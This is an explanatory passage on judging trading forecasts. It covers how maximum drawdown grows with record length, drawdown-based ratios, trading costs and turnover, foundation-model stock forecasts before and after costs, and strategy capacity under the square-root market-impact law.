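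Good strategies can break drawdown limits by bad luck. *Two centuries of trend following* (2014) puts the typical length of a drawdown at $1/S^2$ years for a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of $S$. With a ratio of 0.7, typical drawdowns last two years, and four years is not exceptional. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how bad the current drawdown has to be before the manager should doubt the assumed Sharpe ratio. After ten years with a true ratio of 1, there is a 5% chance that the current drawdown is deeper than 1.5 times the annual volatility, and a 5% chance that it has lasted more than 2.1 years. With a ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that it has lasted seven years or more.

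### Longer records have deeper drawdowns

Maximum drawdown can only stay the same or increase as a record gets longer. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, worked out how fast it grows when the account's value follows a steady trend of $\mu$ a year plus normally distributed noise with a volatility of $\sigma$ a year. Over $T$ years, the expected maximum drawdown is

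$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi T}{2}} \quad \text{if } \mu = 0$$

$$\approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{2\mu^2 T}{\sigma^2}\right) + 0.577\right] \quad \text{if } \mu > 0 \text{ and } T \text{ is long}$$

It therefore grows with the square root of time when there is no trend and with the logarithm of time when the trend is upward. With a downward trend it grows in proportion to time. (The second formula uses the exact constant that Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, found in place of an earlier numerical estimate.)

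When an account trends upward, its expected deepest fall grows with the logarithm of time because the account keeps returning to its peak, and each new peak gives it another chance of a deep fall. The probability that a fall exceeds a given depth shrinks exponentially with the depth, so ten times as many chances add only a fixed amount to the expected deepest fall. An account without a trend can move further and further from its peak.

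This comparison uses two strategies with a volatility of 10%, one that earns 10% a year and one with an average return of zero. The second formula gives values that are too low for short records, so the figures for the profitable strategy come from the original paper's numerical table, which Wuertz included in code for the statistics language R.

| Length of record | Expected maximum drawdown, no average return | Expected maximum drawdown, 10% a year |
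|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 3 years | 21.7 points | 13.4 points |
| 5 years | 28.0 points | 15.5 points |
| 20 years | 56.0 points | 21.8 points |

The profitable strategy is equally good throughout, but its expected maximum drawdown is two thirds larger after five years than after one. A difference in record length can therefore hide a large difference in skill. In Landolfi's simulations, the median maximum drawdown was 0.90 times annual volatility for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a one-year record, and 0.96 times for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a five-year record. Comparing the raw figures would slightly favor the much worse strategy.

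Records of unequal length therefore can't be compared directly. The simplest solution is to use only the dates both records cover. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, instead proposed scaling laws that convert drawdown-based ratios to a common length. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the table implies a factor of 9.3/15.5, or 0.6, for converting a five-year maximum drawdown to a one-year figure.

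Maximum drawdown also depends on how often the account is valued. Measured only every fifth day, A's would be 1.0 points instead of 2.0, and B's would be zero. Harding, Nakou and Nejjar, in *The Pros and Cons of “Drawdown” as a Statistical Measure of Risk*, point out that this puts managed futures funds, which value their positions daily, at a disadvantage to hedge funds that do so less often. The American futures regulator requires futures managers to disclose their worst drawdown, but defines it using month-end values, so a fall and recovery within one month would not count.

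### Ratios and indices

Several ratios replace the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio with a drawdown:

- The Calmar ratio is the compound annual return divided by the maximum drawdown over the same period. Terry Young, who introduced it in 1991, used the last 36 months.
- The MAR ratio is the same calculation over the whole record since the strategy began.
- The Sterling ratio, in its original form, is the average annual return divided by the average of each year's largest drawdown plus 10 percentage points. Its inventor reportedly added the 10 points because Treasury bills yielded about 10% at the time.

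Definitions vary, and some subtract the interest on safe assets from the return. CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios Maximum Drawdown and Optimal Portfolio Strategy* (2013) warns that the Calmar ratio cannot be rescaled for different periods as the Sharpe ratio can. The problem is worse for the MAR ratio because it tends to fall as a strategy ages. Dividing the 10% return in the example by the expected maximum drawdown gives about 1.1 after one year, 0.64 after five and 0.46 after twenty. Young's definition avoids this by using a fixed 36 months, but it ignores any earlier crash.

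Other measures use more than the single largest drawdown. The ulcer index, which Peter Martin devised in 1987, is the square root of the average squared drawdown, so both deep and long falls raise it. It is 1.19 points for A and 0.21 for B. *Portfolio optimization with drawdown constraints* (Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2004) defines conditional drawdown at risk (CDaR) as the average of the worst $1-\beta$ share of drawdowns. With $\beta = 0.8$, this is the average of the worst fifth, or two days in the ten-day example. CDaR is then 1.95 points for A and 0.40 for B. It equals the average drawdown when $\beta$ is zero and becomes the maximum drawdown as $\beta$ approaches one.

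### One bad episode

Harding and colleagues at the investment firm Winton Capital Management objected that maximum drawdown is a single number from a single history and so has a large error. Landolfi's figures support this. Over three years, strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 have a median maximum drawdown of 1.45 times their annual volatility. Even among strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 1, more than a tenth exceed that multiple.

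Averaging reduces the error, and Harding and colleagues suggested using the average of the ten worst five-day losses. The average drawdown also stops growing as the record gets longer. For the strategy that earns 10% with 10% volatility, it settles at $\sigma^2/2\mu$, or 5 percentage points.

In *Drawdown Measures*, Korn, Möller and Schwehm (2019) tested how well different measures identify skilled managers. They simulated managers who each held 100 stocks from the MSCI World index of large companies between 1999 and 2019. Half the managers picked at random, and the other half had a 60% chance of correctly predicting whether a stock would beat the median over the next year. Korn and colleagues then classified the half with the smallest drawdowns over a year as skilled. Using average drawdown, they were right about 74% of the time, and at least 62% of the time in each of the 210 overlapping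 one-year periods. Maximum drawdown was much less accurate, and in some periods it did worse than random guessing.

The Sharpe ratio identified skilled managers better than any of the drawdown ratios, which divide returns by drawdowns. When returns are negative, a larger denominator raises either kind of ratio. This distorts drawdown ratios more because big losses and big drawdowns usually come together, so a manager who lost 50% can rank above one who lost 42%.

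Yan and Riley, however, found that mutual funds' maximum drawdowns persist over time and help to predict later performance. Among funds with relatively strong past returns, those with low past drawdowns later earned an average of 2.40% a year in alpha, the return beyond what a fund's exposure to the market and similar factors explains. This is consistent with the objection about noise, because errors in a noisy measure largely cancel out across many funds. Maximum drawdown can therefore be useful as one criterion among several for choosing a group of funds and still be a poor way to judge a single forecaster.

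Simulation estimates the range of maximum drawdowns that could have occurred. The analyst assumes an average return and a volatility, generates thousands of artificial records of the same length and finds the maximum drawdown of each. Burkhardt and colleagues did this for a manager with a 12% average return, 20% volatility and a worst drawdown so far of 41%. The chance of a drawdown deeper than 41% was 0.1% over the next year and 23.4% over the next ten. Goldberg and Mahmoud's conditional expected drawdown is the average of the worst maximum drawdowns in such a distribution, for example the worst tenth. Molyboga and Lahelec, in *Portfolio management with drawdown-based measures*, subtract each component's average return before calculating a similar measure, so that a high average return due to luck doesn't make a portfolio look safe.

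Simulated drawdowns depend on their assumptions, including the Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio of 1 estimated from three years of returns has a standard error of about 0.7. When Landolfi let the true ratio vary by that much, the maximum drawdown exceeded by one record in ten rose by 23%, from 1.88 to 2.32 times the annual volatility.

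## Turnover and trading costs

In the ten-day example, forecaster C scores best on errors, direction and Sharpe ratio, but none of these measures include the cost of changing its position almost every day.

### What a trade costs

A share's ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and its bid is the highest price at which anyone is offering to buy. If the ask is $100.05 and the bid is $99.95, a trader who buys at once pays 5 cents more than the midpoint of $100, and one who sells at once receives 5 cents less. This 5 cents, or 5 basis points (bp), is the half-spread. Buying a share and selling it again costs the full spread of 10 bp even if the price hasn't moved. Brokers may also charge a commission, short sellers pay a fee to borrow shares, and large orders push the price against the trader.

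Spreads vary widely across shares. According to *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019), the most common spread in 2014 was 5 bp, but equal-weighted strategies from academic papers typically paid 67 bp because they also traded shares with very wide spreads.

Records of actual trades cover only some shares and years, so researchers often estimate spreads from closing prices. Some closing trades take place at the bid and others at the ask, so the recorded price bounces even when the share's value is constant. If $c$ is the half-spread, this bouncing gives successive price changes a covariance of $-c^2$, so researchers can estimate $c$ from that covariance. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, used a refinement of this method whose estimates have a 96.5% correlation with those from actual trades.

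### Turnover and net return

Turnover is the value traded in a period as a share of the portfolio's value. Two-way turnover counts both purchases and sales, while one-way turnover counts only one of them. If a trader with a $1 million portfolio sells $200,000 of shares and buys $200,000 of others, one-way turnover is 20% and two-way turnover is 40%. In terms of portfolio weights, two-way turnover is

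$$TO_t = \sum_i \left| w_{i,t} - \tilde w_{i,t} \right|$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of asset $i$ after trading and $\tilde w_{i,t}$ is its weight just before, which differs from the last chosen weight because prices have moved. If each dollar traded costs $c$, the half-spread plus any commission, then

$$r^{\text{net}}_t = r^{\text{gross}}_t - c \times TO_t$$

The formula must use two-way turnover because the trader pays $c$ on every purchase and every sale. Using one-way turnover would halve the calculated cost.

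The break-even cost is the value of $c$ at which net profit is zero:

$$c^* = \frac{\text{total gross profit}}{\text{total two-way turnover}}$$

The break-even cost is useful when trading costs are uncertain. A strategy with a break-even cost of 80 bp can remain profitable even if the spread is poorly estimated, but one with a break-even cost of 3 bp probably can't.

### The ten-day example after costs

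Suppose each unit traded costs 20 bp, including the opening and closing trades. A buys one unit on day 1 and sells it after day 10, so it trades two units. B starts short, switches to long on day 5 and back to short on day 7. Each switch takes two units, one to close the old position and one to open the new one, so B trades six units. C holds no position on days 3, 6 and 9, goes short on day 7 and long again on day 8, and trades ten units.

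| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | −0.5% | +4.9% | +1.8% |
| Units traded | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Cost at 20 bp a unit | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Net profit | −0.9% | +3.7% | −0.2% |
| Break-even cost | none | 82 bp | 18 bp |
| Daily Sharpe ratio, gross | −0.05 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Daily Sharpe ratio, net | −0.09 | 0.38 | −0.09 |

C loses money despite its perfect record on direction, because its average gain on the seven days it trades is only 0.26%, and it trades 1.4 units for each of those days. Borrowing to hold 6.2 units, as C would need to match B's risk before costs, would increase its loss from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

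### Forecasts that change quickly

Forecasters can have the same accuracy and gross profit but very different trading costs. Suppose three forecasters each trade one unit of an asset that moves by 1% a day on average, and each predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time. If they are no better at predicting large moves than small ones, each earns 10 bp a day, or about 25% a year, before costs. They differ only in how similar each day's forecast is to the next. For normally distributed forecasts, that similarity determines how often the predicted direction reverses.

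| Correlation between one day's forecast and the next | Average time between reversals | Units traded a year | Net profit a year at 20 bp | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 252 | −25% | 10 bp |
| 0.9 | 7 days | 72 | +11% | 35 bp |
| 0.99 | 22 days | 23 | +21% | 111 bp |

Costs also limit the benefit of making many bets. If each bet wins or loses 1%, the forecaster who is right 51% of the time earns only 2 bp per bet on average. If every bet needs its own purchase and sale, the break-even cost is 1 bp per unit traded, however many bets there are. At a cost of 5 bp per unit, each extra bet would lose 8 bp on average.

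### Ways to trade less

Because spread costs are proportional to the amount traded, the best rule has a no-trade band, a range of forecasts within which the trader leaves the position alone. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) derived the exact rule for a trader with one asset and a limit on position size. Under this rule, the trader switches between the largest long position and the largest short position only when the forecast passes a threshold that depends on the cost. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) extended this to many assets.

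At 20 bp a unit, C's forecasts justify hardly any trading. Switching from long to short for day 7 and back gains 0.6% compared with staying long, but costs 0.8%. Leaving the market on a day with a forecast of zero costs 0.4% and has no expected benefit. Judging by C's forecasts, the best plan is to buy on day 1 and hold to the end, for an expected net profit of 0.8%. A follows this plan and loses 0.9%, because the three large moves that C didn't foresee total −1.7%. The plan is better on average than C's original trading, but it keeps the trader in the market on the days with the biggest moves.

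For portfolios of many shares, Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend a buy/hold spread, which sets a stricter threshold for buying a share than for keeping it. For example, the trader buys a share when its forecast rises into the top 10% and sells only when it falls out of the top 20%. A share that drops from the 91st percentile to the 89th has almost as good a forecast as its replacement, so swapping them would cost more than it earned.

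They tried three remedies on a standard momentum portfolio, which buys shares that have done well over the past year and shorts those that have done badly. The results are monthly averages.

| Remedy | Gross return | Cost | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only shares that are cheap to trade | 0.66% | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| Rebalance a third of the portfolio each month | 0.62% | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Buy/hold spread | 0.77% | 0.26% | 0.51% |

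Rebalancing more slowly saved as much as the buy/hold spread, but gave up more profit because some of the positions were out of date.

Another remedy is to trade only part of the way towards the desired position. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, assumed that the cost of a trade rises with the square of its size, as it roughly does for traders large enough to move prices. Small trades are then very cheap, so there is no reason for a no-trade band. The best rule is to trade a little every period:

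$$x_t = (1-k)\,x_{t-1} + k \times \text{aim}_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the position and $k$ is the fraction of the gap that the trader closes each period, which is smaller when costs are higher. The aim is the position that would be best without costs if each signal were first divided by $1 + \phi m$, where $\phi$ is the share of its strength that the signal loses each period and $m$ is larger when costs are higher. A signal that fades before the trader can build a position therefore gets very little weight.

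They tested the rule on 15 commodity futures from 1996 to 2009, forecasting returns from past price changes over five days, one year and five years. The five-day signal lost half its strength in 2.4 days, the one-year signal in 206 days and the five-year signal in 700 days. With the costs and risk aversion they chose, the trader closes only about 4% of the gap to the target portfolio each day. The five-year signal keeps 98% of its original weight, the one-year signal 93% and the five-day signal 15%. After costs, the rule earned a Sharpe ratio about 20% higher than the best rule that looked only one period ahead. They estimated the forecasts on the same data they used for the test, so the result is evidence for the trading rule, not the forecasts.

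Trading part of the way toward the target position amounts to holding a moving average of past forecasts, and *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026) restates Gârleanu and Pedersen's result in this form. If a single signal fades at the same rate as the trader adjusts the position, the target should be half as large as it would be without trading costs.

Smoothing positions reduces gross profit only slightly. Suppose successive daily forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 and the unsmoothed position is proportional to the forecast. A trader who closes a quarter of the gap between the current position and the unsmoothed one each day, and scales up to the same risk, trades 61% less and gives up only about 10% of the gross Sharpe ratio, so the break-even trading cost more than doubles.

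### Foundation models before costs

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (revised November 2026), give one of the most thorough comparisons of forecasting models for shares, and their results show how much trading costs matter. They tested the public versions of Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM unchanged, fine-tuned them (continued their training) on share returns, and trained smaller versions from scratch on financial data alone. They mainly compared these with CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. CatBoost is far smaller than a foundation model and takes far less computing power to train.

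Each model used an American share's returns over the past 5, 21, 252 or 512 trading days to forecast its excess return for the next day. The test ran from 2001 to 2023. Rahimikia and colleagues retrained every model each year on data up to the end of the previous year, except the public models, which stayed fixed. Each day a simulated trader ranked the shares by forecast, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth, with half of the total position on each side and equal amounts in every share. The out-of-sample R² uses a forecast of zero as its benchmark. These are the results with 512 days of past returns, before costs.

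| Model | R² | Direction right | Return a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, public | −1.4% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.9% | 50.3% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch | −0.6% | 51.4% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, public | −2.8% | 49.8% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −147% | 50.0% | −4.1% | −0.73 |
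| TimesFM, trained from scratch | −15% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 3.61 |

CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was between 5.70 and 6.72 for all four lengths of history, even though its R² was never above zero and it predicted the direction correctly only about 51% of the time. The fundamental law explains this result. Toto, another public foundation model, was an even more extreme case, with an R² of −111% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. The scale of its forecasts was badly wrong, but they ranked the shares well.

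Fine-tuning often reduced the errors without making the forecasts useful. With 21 days of history, it improved the R² of Chronos from −24% to −2.3%, but the Sharpe ratio only rose from −2.52 to −0.25. The highest Sharpe ratio across all the fine-tuned versions of Chronos and TimesFM was 0.07. The original training data of the public models may also have included data from the test period, which would inflate their results if it had any effect.

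Training from scratch on more data helped TimesFM in particular. Adding returns from other countries and monthly company characteristics to its training data raised its Sharpe ratio to 7.62. Replacing the company characteristics with randomly generated curves gave 7.07, which means much of the benefit didn't come from financial information.

Nearly all of the profit came from small companies. Among the smallest quarter of companies, CatBoost's portfolio returned 126% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 12.69. Among the largest quarter, it returned 1.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.16. Weighting the holdings by market value reduced CatBoost's Sharpe ratio for all shares from 6.39 to 0.32.

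Some of the small-company profit may not have been obtainable in practice. Closing prices bounce between the bid and the ask, so a model that buys yesterday's losers will seem to profit even if no share's value has changed. Rahimikia and colleagues do not identify the cause of the high ratios, but they report that daily returns tended to reverse. The public Chronos model had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99 when given five days of history, apparently because it predicted that recent moves would continue.

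### Charging for positions instead of trades

Rahimikia and colleagues then subtracted costs of 20 or 40 bp a day. In a third version they charged 11 bp for larger companies and 21 bp for smaller ones, figures from an earlier study of actual trading costs. With 512 days of history, the Sharpe ratios were as follows:

| Model | No costs | 20 bp | 40 bp | 11 or 21 bp by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
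| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, trained from scratch | 3.61 | −2.43 | −8.48 | −1.76 |
| TimesFM, with random curves added | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

With trading costs of 40 bp, every model in the comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio for every length of history. At 20 bp, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was negative for all four lengths, and the highest for any model was 0.06.

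These charges apply to all the positions the trader holds each day, including shares kept from the day before, so they do not depend on turnover. A daily charge of 20 bp takes 20 bp × 252, or 50.4 percentage points, off every strategy's yearly return, whether it replaces its whole portfolio every day or never trades.

If a trader replaces the whole portfolio each day, two-way turnover is 200% a day, because they sell everything and buy the same amount again. CatBoost's gross return, before trading costs, is 18.6 basis points a day.

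| Share of portfolio replaced each day | Daily cost at 20 bp per dollar traded | CatBoost's break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 bp | 9 bp |
| Half | 20 bp | 19 bp |
| A tenth | 4 bp | 93 bp |

The study's charge of 20 bp equals a true trading cost of 20 bp only if half the portfolio changes every day. Rankings of next-day returns probably change a lot overnight, so the strategies would need very low trading costs. The share replaced could also differ between models, and we cannot tell from a charge on positions which model is cheapest to follow.

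In the ten-day example, charging 20 bp for each day with a position would cost A and B 2.0% each and C 1.4%, because C is out of the market for three days. C would then make a net profit of 0.4% instead of a net loss of 0.2%.

### Well-known strategies after costs

Researchers had already found that many published strategies do poorly after costs. Novy-Marx and Velikov examined 23 of the best-known return patterns in American shares, mostly with data from 1963 onwards, and charged each trade its estimated half-spread. Most of the patterns came from simple rules, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts (value) or shares that fell last month (reversal). The portfolios held the top and bottom tenth of shares, weighted by market value.

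The table shows monthly results for five of the patterns. Turnover is one-way for each of the long and short sides, so the whole strategy's two-way turnover is four times as large. Dividing the gross return by this two-way turnover gives the break-even cost.

| Strategy | Gross return | Turnover of each side | Cost | Net return | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.47% | 2.9% | 0.05% | +0.42% | 404 bp |
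| Momentum | 1.33% | 34.5% | 0.65% | +0.68% | 96 bp |
| Industry momentum | 0.93% | 90.1% | 1.22% | −0.29% | 26 bp |
| Reversal | 0.37% | 90.9% | 1.65% | −1.28% | 10 bp |
| Industry momentum and reversal combined | 1.61% | 91.0% | 1.45% | +0.16% | 44 bp |

The cost per dollar traded was about 30 to 50 bp for all five, so most of the difference in total costs came from turnover. Industry momentum had twice the gross return of the value strategy but lost money after costs. The combined strategy had the highest gross return of all 23 patterns, and costs took nine tenths of it.

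A buy/hold spread cut turnover by 41% and trading costs by 42% on average. For momentum, it lowered the gross return from 1.33% to 1.20% a month but raised the net return from 0.68% to 0.85%. Even with such remedies, only two of the strategies with a monthly turnover above 50% made a statistically significant net profit, while most of those below 50% did.

Trading probably costs less today than these averages, because spreads fell sharply after 2000. Novy-Marx and Velikov also describe a study by Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, who used private trading records and found costs less than a tenth as large as earlier research suggested, though mainly for shares in larger companies and over a shorter period. But profits have shrunk too. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite McLean and Pontiff, who found that trading on 82 patterns earned 35% less on average after researchers published them.

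### Machine-learning strategies after costs

In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found that machine-learning strategies for picking shares made much smaller profits without very small companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high market volatility. They found that trading costs reduced profits further because turnover was high, but still concluded that the models identify mispriced shares.

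Later work disputes how much of the profit disappears. *The Expected Returns of Machine-Learning Strategies*, an article on the research-summary website Quantpedia, describes a neural network strategy that combined many known patterns. Its turnover was above 50%, but its alpha after costs was still 1.20%, with a t-statistic of 3.46. The usual remedies reduced its turnover and costs but did not improve its net performance, whereas the buy/hold spread did improve net performance in Novy-Marx and Velikov's tests. Reducing turnover can fail to help when a model's most profitable forecasts also fade fastest.

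Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, argue against the usual practice of training a model to predict gross returns and only then considering how to trade on the predictions. With American shares from 1981 to 2020, a portfolio built this way, without regard to trading costs, had a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before costs and a negative return after them. The costs arose because the simulated investor, who had $10 billion by 2020, placed orders large enough to move prices. A small investor would have paid much less.

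A second method kept the same forecasts but accounted for trading costs when choosing trades. Its net Sharpe ratio was positive, but the investor would still have been better off in safe assets until Jensen and colleagues tuned the method further. Their preferred method trains the model to choose positions directly, with trading costs as part of the training objective. Its net Sharpe ratio was about 20% higher than that of the tuned second method. The model trained with costs relied most on value and company quality, which change slowly, while models trained without regard to costs depended heavily on short-term reversals.

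## Capacity: how much money a forecast can trade

Spreads and commissions take about the same share of every dollar traded, regardless of the trader's size. Market impact, which is how far a trader's own order moves the price against them, takes a larger share as orders grow. This is why a forecast can earn money for a small trader but lose money for a large one. A strategy's capacity is the most capital it can trade before its net return falls below an acceptable level.

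### The square-root law

At any moment, only a limited number of shares are on offer near the current price. Traders who want more have to pay higher prices or wait for new sellers, so they usually split a large order into many small trades over hours or days. Researchers call the whole sequence a metaorder. According to *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018), a metaorder of $Q$ shares moves the price on average by

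$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where $V$ is the number of shares the whole market trades in a day, $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility and $Y$ is a constant, usually not far from 1. If $Y$ is 1 and the share's volatility is 2% a day, an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 20 bp, and an order four times as large moves it by 40 bp. The price also follows a square root while the order is being filled, so the average cost is two thirds of the final move.

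*The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes one explanation, in which the number of shares for sale at each price is proportional to that price's distance from the current price. The total within a distance $d$ is then proportional to $d^2$, so buying four times as many shares moves the price only twice as far.

### Tests of the law

Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, studied 29,509 orders in S&P 500 shares that Citigroup handled between December 2001 and June 2003. They split impact into a permanent part, which remains after trading ends, and a temporary part, which is the cost of trading quickly. The permanent part was roughly proportional to order size. The temporary part grew with trading speed raised to the power 0.600, with a standard error of 0.038, so they rejected a square-root exponent of 0.5. They estimated that buying 10% of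 a day's volume in IBM would cost 32 bp over a tenth of a day and 18 bp over half a day. The square-root law with $Y = 1$ gives 33 bp at any speed.

*Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses much better data, covering eight years of trading by every account in all the liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent averaged 0.489 across stocks and equalled one half within statistical error, both for individual stocks and for individual traders. This contradicts two well-known models in which the exponent varies from stock to stock. It doesn't directly contradict Almgren and colleagues, whose exponent relates price impact, with its permanent part removed, to the speed of trading rather than the total size of the order.

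Smaller studies can't estimate the exponent precisely. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed 1,012 metaorders in Apple shares and estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66. This interval rules out impact proportional to size (an exponent of 1), but not an exponent of 0.6.

*Co-impact* (2018) found that the law works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. For smaller orders, prices move more than the law predicts, partly because other traders are often buying or selling the same share at the same time. On days with only one metaorder in the data, the law fits almost perfectly.

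Researchers don't agree on what causes the square-root law, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) acknowledges. Bonart notes that the random price movement over a series of trades grows with the square root of their number, and assumes that an order's average impact is about as large. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that random movement has no preferred direction, so it can't explain why buying pushes the price up on average. *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) had already warned against confusing the two square roots. The cause matters for small orders because, in the theory of *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), impact is proportional to trading speed when trading is slow, which would make slow trading cheaper than the square-root law implies.

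### From impact to capacity

Suppose a forecast earns 10 bp for each dollar traded, before costs, and trading costs an average of $200\sqrt{q}$ bp, where $q$ is the order's share of daily volume. The law gives this cost for a share with a volatility of 3% a day and $Y = 1$. The net edge per dollar is

$$10 - 200\sqrt{q}$$

which reaches zero when $\sqrt{q} = 0.05$, or $q = 0.25\%$. Total profit is proportional to $q\,(10 - 200\sqrt{q})$. It peaks where its derivative, $10 - 300\sqrt{q}$, is zero, so $q = 1/900$, or about 0.11% of daily volume. That is four ninths of the break-even size, and a third of the edge is left.

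For a share with a daily volume of $100 million, the results are:

| Order | Share of daily volume | Cost | Net edge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 2.0 bp | 8.0 bp | $8 |
| $62,500 | 0.0625% | 5.0 bp | 5.0 bp | $31 |
| $111,111 | 0.11% | 6.7 bp | 3.3 bp | $37 |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 10.0 bp | 0 | $0 |
| $500,000 | 0.5% | 14.1 bp | −4.1 bp | −$207 |

The break-even size is the square of the edge divided by the cost coefficient, here $(10/200)^2$. Doubling the edge quadruples capacity, and doubling the share's volatility cuts it to a quarter. A half-spread of 2 bp leaves 8 bp to pay for impact and reduces the break-even size from 0.25% to 0.16% of daily volume. The profit-maximizing size, as a fraction of the break-even size, is less sensitive to the exact cost law. It is 46% if the law's exponent is 0.6 and 50% if cost is proportional to size.

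Vangelisti (2006), in *The Capacity of an Equity Strategy*, written for the investment firm GMO, distinguishes three definitions of capacity:

- Terminal capacity is the size at which the net return reaches zero ($250,000 in the table).
- Threshold capacity is the size at which the net return falls below a stated target ($62,500 if the target is 5 bp).
- Wealth-maximising capacity is the size at which total profit peaks ($111,111).

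Vangelisti recommends threshold capacity, because clients invest on the promise of a particular return. A firm paid a percentage of the assets it manages has an incentive to exceed all three capacities, at least until its clients notice the lower returns.

Terminal and threshold capacity depend on the average return per dollar, which is higher than the return on the last dollar. At $62,500 the average dollar earns 5 bp, but an extra dollar adds only 2.5 bp because it raises the cost of trading all the others. *Capacity Analysis for Equity Funds* (O'Neill, Schmidt and Warren, 2017) therefore sets capacity at the size beyond which additional money would earn less than a minimum return. If that minimum is zero, capacity is the wealth-maximising size.

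### A fast signal and a slow one

Two forecasters can swap places as capital grows. Suppose both trade the same 100 shares, each with a daily volume of $100 million and the cost formula above, and both portfolios have a volatility of 10% a year. The fast forecaster earns 25% a year before costs, a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, and trades an amount equal to its whole capital every day. The slow forecaster earns 10%, a Sharpe ratio of 1, and trades a tenth of its capital a day. With 250 trading days a year, these are the results after impact:

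| Capital | Fast: net return | Slow: net return | Fast: yearly profit | Slow: yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20.0% | 9.8% | $0.20 million | $0.10 million |
| $10 million | 9.2% | 9.5% | $0.92 million | $0.95 million |
| $100 million | −25.0% | 8.4% | −$25 million | $8.4 million |

The fast forecaster is more profitable than the slow one only below about $10 million. It breaks even at $25 million and makes at most about $0.93 million a year, while the slow one breaks even at $4 billion and makes up to $59 million. With square-root costs, capacity rises with the square of the gross return but falls with the cube of turnover, so the tenfold difference in turnover has a large effect here.

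The table treats each day's order as separate, which overstates the slow forecaster's capacity. If the slow forecaster builds each position over ten days, the law applies to the ten orders as one metaorder, and the break-even capital falls to $400 million, still 16 times the fast forecaster's. A trader with $100 million could use both forecasters, putting at most about $11 million behind the fast one.

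### Machine-learned portfolios at different sizes

Jensen and colleagues compare portfolios by their implementable efficient frontier, the highest net return available at each level of risk. They limited the test to roughly the 1,000 largest American companies, which are the cheapest to trade. For their investor with $10 billion by 2020, a plain long-short portfolio and the two methods that allow for costs gave these yearly results:

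| Method | Gross Sharpe ratio | Trading cost | Net Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the top tenth of forecasts, short the bottom tenth | 1.10 | 197% | −11.87 |
| Forecast returns, then allow for costs when trading | 1.36 | 2.4% | 1.11 |
| Learn positions directly, with costs in the objective | 1.43 | 0.8% | 1.38 |

Learning positions directly earned an investor with $1 billion a net 22% a year above the safe rate, and an investor with $10 billion 19%, both at a volatility of 14%. Ten times the capital lowered the return by three percentage points but raised yearly profit from about $220 million to $1.9 billion. In the model, the best portfolio's size in dollars approaches a fixed limit as the investor's capital grows, and any further money goes into safe assets.

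Market impact also makes the Sharpe ratio depend on leverage. Larger positions need larger trades, and Jensen and colleagues prove that the net Sharpe ratio falls as the investor takes more risk. Two traders with the same forecasts and capital can therefore report different net Sharpe ratios because one borrowed more.

These figures depend on the assumption that price impact is proportional to order size and is 10 bp for an order of 1% of daily volume. Under a square-root law with the same impact at 1%, the impact would be 3.2 bp instead of 1 bp for an order a tenth as large, and 32 bp instead of 100 bp for one ten times as large. Jensen and colleagues therefore probably understate the trading costs of small investors and overstate those of very large ones.

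### Why capacity estimates vary

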